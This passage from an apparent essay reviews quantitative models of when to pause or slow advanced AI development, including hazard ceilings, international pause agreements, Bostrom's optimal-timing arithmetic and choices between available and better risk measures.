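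This favours an early pause, but it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. Gan also tests what happens if stronger models teach researchers more. If safety research became three times as productive by the end, starting a 12-month pause at once would still be best. If half of the early knowledge also stopped being useful for later models, waiting until month 9 would be best. Even then, waiting would cut the risk of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

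The scenario starts with models far more capable than those of 2023, so it cannot show whether a pause that year would have helped. In Gan's terms, Amodei claims that m was close to zero then. Because w was probably tiny too, a pause would have barely changed the risk in either direction.

### Whether protection can arrive in time

Supporters of pacing often want to promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline that keeps a rival from taking the lead. Gan asks whether a regulator could keep both promises. The ceiling in the scenario is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so development may take at most 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay).

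With no safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. That hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months (5.8 × 2.9), well inside the 30-month limit.

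Everything then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Let a be its productivity compared with Gan's estimate. The minimum time is

t = 17.2/a months

If a is 0.57, the work takes all 30 months, and if a is lower, no rule can satisfy both promises. In practice a must be higher than 0.57, because a laboratory that uses all its computing power for safety has none left to develop the technology.

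One policy that can work is for the laboratory to put all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then carry out the original development a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by then it has four times as much and can do the same capability research with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, leaving the rest for further safety research. This keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. When a is 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

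This leaves customers without services until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the services' value. If regulators could rule out any productivity below Gan's estimate, the laboratory would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start. Customers would then lose only 4.1 percent over five years, and at that productivity the risk would again be about 8 percent. Both loss figures assume that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which a company with no customers for 30 months would find it hard to pay for.

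Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan estimates it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that outside safety assessments and a cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, and treats these measures as equivalent to a 12-month pause. If research were less productive than this estimate, a regulator who kept strictly to the hazard ceiling would need a longer delay: 25 months if it were half as productive, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

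Rules that fix how a laboratory divides its computing power have the opposite drawback, because they make the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain. In Gan's scenario, one such rule limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and uses the full year of delay. If safety research achieved nothing, this would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use models that are 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because this adds time near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Amodei's waiting period is a much shorter version of the second rule, so it too could do harm if nobody used the time well.

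An early pause depends less on this. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the laboratory would later pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This estimate assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the step hazard per month. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that if the hazard rises faster than that, catching up after a pause could add to the risk.

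### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company decides in each period how far to advance a technology and cannot later reverse the advance. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and people learn which it is by using more of it and by waiting. The company may learn more than a regulator does and may bear only part of the harm. An adaptive speed limit sets a maximum level of the technology for each date, based on what the regulator knows by then. The company pays no tax below the limit and may advance as slowly as it likes.

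Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other combination of taxes and limits gives society a better guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however much of the harm it ignores. They first set an upper bound. The company might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator could do no better than to choose the path directly. So no policy can guarantee a better result than that path would give.

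Next, they show that a limit set along the same path always does at least as well. If a company advances right up to the limit, it produces the result the regulator would have chosen. If it stays below the limit, it has a reason to be careful, such as bad news from its own tests or a wish to see more evidence. Society also has reason to welcome that caution, because the company is more willing to take risks than society is.

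Suppose another step forward would bring society a gain of 10 units if it is safe and a loss of 40 if it is not, and the company would bear only half the loss. Society should stop if the chance of danger is above 20 percent, but the company stops only above 33 percent. If the company learns from private tests that the chance is 40 percent, it stops, as society would want. If everyone agrees the chance is 25 percent, the company would go ahead against society's interest unless the limit stopped it.

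Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator will never have reason to abandon, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may hold back or rush ahead to influence them. The result still holds if people use the time both to learn about the technology and to make it safer.

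The proof assumes the company is at least as willing to take risks as society. A speed limit would not speed up a company that was too cautious, perhaps because it feared lawsuits. The model also assumes that there is only one company, so no rival can overtake it, and that the regulator can measure the technology's level and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle how strict the limit should be or who should set it. Under Amodei's proposed law, an agency could similarly lengthen the wait as evidence came in, but the law controls which models researchers may use without limiting how capable the next one may be.

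### When a rival keeps going

A country that slows a technology may just give the lead to another country. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country with a rival six months behind. The rival makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the rival therefore needs 12 months to catch up.

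The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe if safety research continues during the pauses.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

An agreement makes a 12-month pause only slightly safer. Its main benefit is to allow a longer pause, since a leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing the technology ends the danger for both, for example by using it for defence. If each country's programme instead remains dangerous until it is complete, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause rises from 7 percent to 79 percent, almost as high as in a race. The case for a long mutual pause therefore depends mostly on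 what the first country to finish can do about the other's programme.

Some domestic rules could increase the total risk if the rival keeps racing. A ceiling on hazard lowers the risk from the leader's own programme from 75 to 65 percent, but the total from both countries rises from 80 to 97 percent. Making the leader's researchers use older models raises the total to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end, when the rival can catch up, with very capable models and weaker safeguards. A rule that throughout gives 5 percent of computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety lowers the total to 41 percent.

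Any agreement also has to deter cheating. Gan supposes that cooperating is worth 2.5 units to a country, cheating successfully 3.2, and cheating and being caught 1. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, so a chance of about 32 percent makes cheating no better than cooperating. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

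Deterrence becomes more expensive the longer a pause lasts. As computing power grows, a rival that secretly broke the agreement could catch up faster, which leaves inspectors less time to detect the violation. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. After about 19 months in Gan's example, monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. With a verified promise that both countries will do the same safety research, the agreement could last about 25 months instead of 19. An agreement between more equal rivals could not last as long, because a country with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

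The payoffs and costs are invented, so these dates illustrate the problem rather than predict how long a real treaty would last. They still matter for the AI Futures Project's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards, because every month of negotiation would use up part of the year that the leader can pause alone. Plan A, one of the deals the group favours, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a limit on how much computing power either country may add during the pause.

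## The case for accepting the risk because delay also costs lives

If a new vaccine would save 1,000 lives a day, delaying it 100 days for a safety trial means that 100,000 people die who would have been saved. The trial may still be worth running, but those deaths have to be weighed against its benefits. The same reasoning applies to delaying superintelligence if it could cure disease and stop ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so each year of delay could mean up to 62 million more deaths.

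Bostrom makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about risky surgery, because people who decline superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts future generations, whose existence depends on what people do now. Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and says that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

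### The 97 percent figure

Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The 40 years is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, 73, and the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, who have a 0.05 to 0.08 percent chance of dying each year. People whose risk stayed at 0.07 percent would live about 1,400 years on average. Using 0.05 or 0.08 percent instead changes the cut-off only slightly, to 98 or 96.8 percent.

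The cut-off depends much more on whether superintelligence would end ageing at all. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33 percent. If a successful launch had a 1 percent chance of ending ageing and otherwise changed nothing, the cut-off would be about 25 percent. That is still very high, because even a small chance of a 1,400-year life adds a lot to the average. The ruin argument for precaution similarly relies on a small chance of an enormous loss.

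Bostrom also assumes that the worst outcome is death. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader feared that whoever controlled the AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant living 1,400 years in conditions as bad as those after success would be good, the cut-off would fall to 49 percent. Another reader noted that the arithmetic is the same for a plan certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The formula shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and he added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting a technology advance.

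### When another month of delay is worth it

People can also launch later, after more safety work. Let p be the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. It follows from the formulas in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that waiting longer raises life expectancy as long as

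r × p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the risk that safety work removes in a year. On the right, m₀(1 − p) is the share of people who die while waiting, multiplied by the chance that the launch would not have killed them. The small term m₁ is a credit for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk is 20 percent, each month of delay has to remove about 0.16 percentage points of risk to justify the lives lost. Safety work that reduces the risk by a tenth each year barely achieves this at first, and the best delay is eight months.

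Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value a year, waiting reduces it too little to justify any delay. If it falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, and if it falls by 90 percent a year, the best delay is 1.7 years.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. The table shows the best delay when safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year.

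| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and each extra year adds less value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

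Discounting favours waiting because most of the benefits of launching are centuries away, so it shrinks them while barely reducing the weight given to dying soon. A better life after launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. Once that life is attractive enough, the chance of reaching it matters most, and safety work improves that chance. Many people probably value ten extra years more if they would otherwise have 30 than if they would otherwise have 1,390, and the last row reflects this preference. It makes them more cautious, but even then Bostrom's model favours launching once the risk has fallen from 50 percent to about 21 percent.

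These delays are probably too short because they are based on a constant death rate of 2.5 percent. That rate gives an average of 40 more years of life, but in a world of about 8.2 billion people it would mean some 205 million deaths a year. The actual figure is 62 million, or 0.76 percent, because most people die old. At that rate, each month of delay has to remove only about 0.045 percentage points of a 20 percent risk to be worthwhile, and the best delay in the top row rises from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but even at twice today's death rate the best delay would be almost five years.

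The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If launching now carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want to wait a year only if safety work in that time would cut the risk by about 8 percentage points. The model assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so a healthy 20-year-old gains from waiting as long as safety improves. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

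### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) and before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He does not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year. A risk that starts at 50 percent is down to 39 percent when AGI arrives. For the next 3.6 months it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year, to 27 percent, and over the following year it falls by a quarter, to 20 percent. By then the easy problems are gone and progress returns to 5 percent a year, so another year would lower the risk by only about one percentage point. The best pause therefore lasts 1.3 years.

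If developers in this scenario could also choose how soon to reach AGI, it would be best to get there immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years earlier, at a risk of 26 percent instead of 20.

The strategy depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes but nobody has yet observed. His main model also leaves out any danger from the finished system before deployment. In Gan's scenario, where the last few months of development were the most dangerous and safety research was productive from the start, an early pause was usually better. In Bostrom's more flexible version, developers end the pause early if the system keeps passing safety tests and wait if it keeps failing. This version helps only if developers are willing to act on the test results.

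Bostrom lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move research into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. One forum reader objected that most of the items on this list describe failed pauses. The list is still relevant, because governments have to choose among the pauses they can carry out.

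### What changes if future people count

Bostrom (2003) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion from an impersonal view. *Astronomical Waste* considers the vast number of happy lives that advanced technology could one day support across the reachable universe. Every year of delay loses some of those lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically cause delays of only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom therefore argued that utilitarians should put safety before speed.

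In the person-affecting model, lowering a 20 percent risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about six months, or nearly two years if the model uses the actual death rate.

The impersonal view does not favour waiting forever, because something else may destroy humanity first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this background danger against the one-off danger of launching. If a successful launch would end a background extinction hazard of h a year, humanity's chance of survival rises with further delay as long as

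r × p > h(1 − p)

This is almost the same condition as before, with the extinction hazard in place of the ordinary death rate. The table shows when it is best to stop waiting if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year. The extinction hazard in the last row is only an illustration.

| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch once the risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of living people, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% |
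| Deaths of living people, at today's actual rate | 0.76% | 6% |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% |

People can want a longer delay without accepting the whole impersonal view. One forum reader reran Bostrom's simplest model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that safety work cuts by 10 percent a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to 6 percent. A fairly small concern for the future therefore removes most of the case for hurrying, at least if safety work keeps making progress.

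### How much risk extra wealth would justify

AI might make people much richer, as well as helping them live longer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk the extra wealth would justify. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and people can stop using it at any time.

How much extinction risk people would accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1 (known as log utility) and a quarter as much if γ is 2. According to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, people with log utility would use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction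 in exchange for a roughly 50-fold increase in consumption.

The calculation compares the benefit of another year of growth with the harm from the risk. Suppose that losing one's life is at first as bad as losing six times one's consumption, a value that reproduces these figures. A 1 percent chance of death is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, so 10 percent growth is worth the risk. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption. With log utility, the multiple rises from six to ten once consumption has grown about 55-fold, and the harm from the risk then equals the benefit of growth. Higher values of γ give very different results.

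| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

For a single gamble on 10 percent growth, Jones likewise finds that people would accept an extinction risk of about 33 percent with log utility, but 2 percent or less when γ is 2 or 3. When γ is above 1, the benefit from consumption has an upper limit, so with γ at 2 and the same value of life, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction.

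Longer life can justify more risk than higher consumption can, because extra years lose their value more slowly. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life and did nothing else, someone who values all years equally would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. In Jones's work too, people tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. So unless extra consumption keeps its value unusually well, the case for accepting a large risk depends on the medical gains.

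### Whether people would want this gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that ordinary people value a very long life as Bostrom's models assume. He expects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing the opposite. Bostrom discusses the view that living much beyond seventy adds little to a life, and suspects that people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it does not show that they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

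Jan Kulveit said in the forum discussion that people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end and the society around them to make sense. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view can be one part of a wider moral outlook. He added that concern for family is a reason for speed as well as for delay, since young people who have time to wait also love parents who do not. He thought AI might help people understand their world better. But he left the strongest reason for delay, the wish that humanity should continue, to a future analysis.

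Another critic, Habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view describes governments better than a view that counts all possible future people equally, because governments spend far more on current citizens than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but denied that they would be indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive had a happy life. This distinction is fair, and the rerun of Bostrom's model suggests that it matters a great deal.

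Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a case for speed that he can disown by saying he was only exploring one view. Bostrom stated the limits of his argument in the paper and in his replies, but some of his wording is less careful. For example, he concludes that surgery is the "appropriate analogy" without mentioning that this holds only if future people are left out. Häggström would also require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

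Several readers questioned whether superintelligence is the only way to prevent so many deaths. They suggested research on ageing, preserving bodies at low temperatures for later revival, and AI tools well short of superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but said it had been slow and would be hard to spread worldwide. One of his models assumes that the death rate drops to its post-launch level as soon as AGI is available. Under that assumption, with a 50 percent initial risk and AGI available now, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future at half the usual rate. He does not estimate how likely such a drop is, and one reader called this a serious gap. If less dangerous AI could prevent half of today's deaths, delaying superintelligence would lead to half as many deaths.

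## Whether to use the measure at hand or look for a better one

People who decide to act against a danger may have only a poor measure available. They can use it anyway, or look for a better one while the danger continues.

### What further thought is worth

If something went wrong with the Space Shuttle's engines during a critical burn, engineers at NASA's Mission Control had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, halt it or redirect the fuel to other engines. Continuing might destroy the shuttle, but halting too early might force the crew to ditch in the ocean. More data could improve the choice, but it took time to read. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), Horvitz and Barry describe software that shows engineers extra data only when it is worth the delay.

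The calculation compares the best choice someone could make now with the choice they would make after more thought. With U for the expected value of a choice, including any harm done by waiting to make it,

net value of further thought = U(choice after the delay) − U(best choice now)

Information that would not change the choice is useless, and reading it does harm if delay makes the outcome worse. The shuttle software already held all the data, so it could calculate whether showing more would change the decision. But a government that pays for a study does not know the result in advance, so it has to weigh each possible result by its probability.

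In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (1991), Horvitz and Rutledge applied the same reasoning to emergency medicine. In one test, their program Protos had to tell heart failure from a dangerous loss of blood volume. The treatments are opposites, and the wrong one could kill the patient. Protos calculated for 115 seconds before recommending treatment for heart failure. When the researchers reran the test with a lower blood pressure, which made delay more harmful, Protos gave the same advice after 30 seconds.

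Protos stopped calculating when one more step had no expected benefit. Because it evaluated only the next step, it sometimes continued through several steps that each seemed worthwhile while the patient's prospects kept getting worse. A committee that keeps extending a study by another month can make the same mistake, so it should set a time limit for the whole study at the start.

### Measure A now or measure B later

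Suppose a danger will last 24 months and has a hazard rate of 2 percent a month. With no protection, the chance of catastrophe is 38 percent. Measure A is available now and halves the hazard rate. A six-month study may produce measure B, which would cut the rate by 90 percent. If the study fails, people can still use A for the remaining 18 months.

| Plan | Risk if the study finds B | Risk if it does not |
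|---|---|---|
| Use A and do no study | 21% | 21% |
| Study first, with no protection | 14% | 26% |
| Use A while studying | 9% | 21% |

Studying first is better than using A alone only if the study has at least a 40 percent chance of success. Going six months without A adds 0.06 to the cumulative hazard. If the study succeeds, the monthly hazard is then 0.8 percentage points lower with B than with A, which reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.144 over 18 months. Dividing 0.06 by 0.144 gives a break-even chance of about 42 percent, and the exact formula for the probability of catastrophe gives 40 percent.

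The answer changes greatly with the length of the danger.

| Length of the danger | Chance of success that justifies studying first |
|---|---|
| 12 months | None is high enough |
| 24 months | 40% |
| 5 years | 11% |
| 10 years | 4% |

With only 12 months left, going six months without protection for a study would not be worthwhile even if the study were certain to succeed, but with ten years left it would be worthwhile even if success were unlikely. In the 24-month case, if the study took longer than about 10.7 months, using A alone would be better even if the study were sure to find B.

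Using A while studying is better still, provided that A does not interfere with B. It is never worse than using A alone, and it is better than studying without protection whether or not the study succeeds. The choice is hard when people cannot do both.

### Searching under a deadline

*On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) studies this choice. Its main example is an entrepreneur who must reach a target by a deadline to get more funding. She can work on her first idea, which may be fundamentally flawed, or search for a safer method. Because she would need time to put a safer method into practice, finding one is worth less as the deadline approaches.

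Suppose that she has 12 months and is 50 percent confident that her first idea is sound. Making a sound first idea work takes six months on average. Finding a new method also takes six months on average, and so does putting it into practice. Each job is equally likely to finish at any moment. Three months of failure with the first idea would lower her confidence in it to 38 percent, by the formula that Liski and Salanié use for years without a disaster. The model then gives these chances of success:

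| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Work on the first idea throughout | 43% |
| First idea for 3 months, search for 6, return to the first idea for 3 | 57% |
| Search throughout | 59% |
| Search for 6 months, then work on the first idea for 6 | 61% |
| Search for about 8 months, then work on the first idea for about 4 | 62% |

In each plan, she stops searching once she finds a new method and uses the remaining time to put it into practice. If she has found nothing after about eight months, a method found that day would have only a 50 percent chance of working in time. That is no better than the chance that her first idea is sound, and that idea needs only one more step. She should therefore go back to it as a last resort.

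Work also takes money and effort, which is a reason to try a promising first idea early. If it succeeds, she finishes quickly without searching. With no deadline, she would try it until her confidence in it fell to a certain level, then search for as long as necessary. When she has a deadline and work takes effort, the best plan takes one of three forms: she works on the first idea throughout, she searches and then works on it, or she tries it, searches and returns to it. She wastes effort if she searches when the first idea would soon have worked, but if she waits too long, she has no time left to use what she finds.

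In all three forms, once she stops searching she never starts again. She stops because too little time is left to use a discovery, and that time keeps shrinking while she works on the first idea. Carnehl and Schneider prove this assuming that the value of a discovery falls faster and faster as the deadline approaches. In a variant where new methods take much longer to put into practice, they find that she may search, try the first idea, search again and then return to the first idea. That exception could matter for catastrophic risks, since a new law or vaccine may take years to bring into use.

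Writers on business call trying the first idea early a false start. It saves time on average, but it lowers the chance of success if the total amounts of work and searching stay the same, as the second and fourth rows of the table show. Greater confidence in the first idea can even lower the overall chance of success by encouraging her to put off the search. Investors can sometimes counter this by setting a shorter deadline, which makes her search at once.

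Carnehl and Schneider suggest that governments may be making a false start on the Paris climate agreement. Governments prefer measures at hand, such as incentives for electric cars, and may turn to larger changes only when the small ones are clearly not enough. Each government may find this the best plan for itself, even though it lowers the chance of meeting the target in time.

That warning is plausible, but the model is not evidence that governments behave this way. It also leaves out most of the benefits of a partial measure. The entrepreneur gains nothing from her first idea until it succeeds, whereas electric cars cut some emissions even if they are not enough. Every hour she spends on one method is also an hour lost to the other, whereas a government can often pay one group to carry out the first measure and another to look for a better one. The warning is strongest when both tasks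 need the same few experts or the same limited time in a legislature.

### When a weak measure blocks a better one

Holding A back during the study is better only if using it has quite a high chance of making B impossible to adopt. In the 24-month example, if the study is certain to find B, that chance must be above 43 percent. If the study has a 50 percent chance of finding B, it must be above 81 percent. If the study has less than a 40 percent chance, using A at once is better even if it is sure to block B.

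A measure can block its successor through lock-in. If the first measure requires expensive equipment that the second would make useless, the equipment's owners have a reason to oppose the second. Rules can become entrenched too, though this is less likely if they expire unless renewed.

Complacency is usually a smaller problem, because it slows the search without ending it. Suppose A reassures people so much that they cut the study's budget, lowering the study's chance of success from 50 percent to 25. The risk of catastrophe is then 18 percent, still lower than the 20 percent from a fully funded study without A. But if people also took more risks because they felt safe, A would no longer halve the hazard, and the risk could be higher with A than without it.

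Of the ways that adopting a weak measure now can hinder a better one later, using up political will comes closest to blocking it outright. A legislature that has just passed a weak law may not return to the subject for years, and the better measure may need its own law. Its supporters can reduce this danger by writing into the first law a review date or a trigger that brings in the better measure. If neither is possible and the better measure is likely to be ready soon, they have a good reason to wait for it.

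A weak measure can also prepare the way for a better one. Registering the most advanced AI systems does little by itself to make them safe, but it shows regulators which companies later rules would affect. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) notes that safety research aimed at the early arrival of powerful AI also builds a community of researchers who can work on other problems if powerful AI arrives later. If A raises the study's chance of success in this way from 40 percent to 60, the risk under the combined plan falls from 16 percent to 14.

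### Good enough and robust choices

These calculations need probabilities that people often do not have. One alternative is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. If the standard is a risk of 25 percent or less, A is good enough and the search ends, even though further study with A in place might have cut the risk to 9 percent. If the standard is 10 percent, no option available today meets it. The result depends almost entirely on the standard, which is hard to set. Munthe also had difficulty saying what is good enough when humanity is at stake.

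*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) offers a better way to decide when to stop analyzing. When a complete analysis is impossible, people should compare the expected benefit of more analysis with the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. On this view, they should accept a lower standard as time runs out. An entrepreneur does something similar when she returns to an idea she had put aside.

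In robust decision-making, people look for a plan that does tolerably well in every case they consider plausible, even if it is not the best in any of them. The table applies this approach to the 24-month example, assuming that the study finds B if B can be found at all.

| Plan | B cannot be found | B can be found and A does not block it | B can be found but A blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use A and do no study | 21% | 21% | 21% |
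| Study first, with no protection | 26% | 14% | 14% |
| Use A while studying | 21% | 9% | 21% |

A decision-maker who wants the best worst case will use A, because studying first could leave a 26 percent risk, and will also do the study, because it can only help. Under minimax regret, studying first is better, because it falls short of the best plan by at most 5 percentage points, while using A during the study could fall short by 7. But if people can rule out the last column, using A while studying is at least as good as the other plans in every case, so it is the right choice under both rules. Making sure that A cannot block B may therefore be more useful than choosing between the rules.

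Regulators can also look for rules that work however a developer learns about a technology's dangers. Before they proposed an adaptive speed limit, Koh and Sanguanmoo found a simple rule of this kind in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). The rule combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments. The tax barely distorts the developer's decision about when to stop, so the regulator has reason to welcome that decision, as with the speed limit.

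Robustness can require large sacrifices. In Gan's scenario, one very pessimistic estimate of how productive safety research is can determine the whole policy, even if hardly anyone thinks that estimate is likely. So someone still has to judge which cases are plausible enough to consider.

### When nobody knows the deadline

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the best time to work on a danger depends on the kind of work. People see distant threats poorly, so research on a specific threat is usually worth more once the threat is close. Someone who starts decades early may work on the wrong threat, or on the wrong part of the right one. Ord thinks research done that early could easily be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

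Other work is more valuable when done early. A change of direction helps more the sooner people make it. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they start early, and an hour spent recruiting people now might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, although Ord was least certain about how much this matters.

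*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gave a reason to do more of the specific research early. If a danger arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on it, so each extra person makes more difference. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work then does ten times as much good when added to 10 other years of work as when added to 100.

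He compared work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years, S, with work for one where it arrives 20 to 70 years from now, L. The relative value of a little extra work is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work the problem will eventually receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. By these estimates, early arrival was much less likely, but extra work on it was worth about 3.3 times as much as extra work on late arrival. That figure falls to about 0.12 with the lowest individual estimates and rises to about 150 with the highest, so the median is a weak guide.

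In a second model, extra work today attracts more work later, so a 1 percent increase now lasts until the deadline. How little work each problem has received so far then replaces the first model's last two ratios. The median estimates make work for the later case about 50 percent more valuable than work for the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models and suggests separate efforts for each case. Measures A and B can be divided in the same way, since A gives protection if the danger comes soon and the study has time to produce results if it comes late.

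Work on the case where AI arrives early can also damage work on the case where it arrives later, because people may stop listening if AI does not arrive when predicted. Cotton-Barratt thinks supporters of work on early arrival can guard against this.

More recent estimates still cover a wide range of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks governments should prepare more for an early date, since those that wait for certainty will be left with only the bluntest responses. But he worries that specialists may already be relying too heavily on an early date. For example, a book takes about five years to have any influence, and he gives such AI only about a one in five chance of arriving by then, so writing the book is still reasonable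 even though it may come too late.

The best division also depends on what each person has to offer. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers can do most to prevent an AI takeover by preparing for AI that arrives within a few years, because they can start immediately. Funders may do more by preparing for AI that arrives in closer to ten years, which gives them time to train people and set up organisations. A field that grows by 10 to 25 percent a year will be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after a decade, but that growth won't help if the danger arrives first.

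## Whether a risk should be judged before or after its outcome is known

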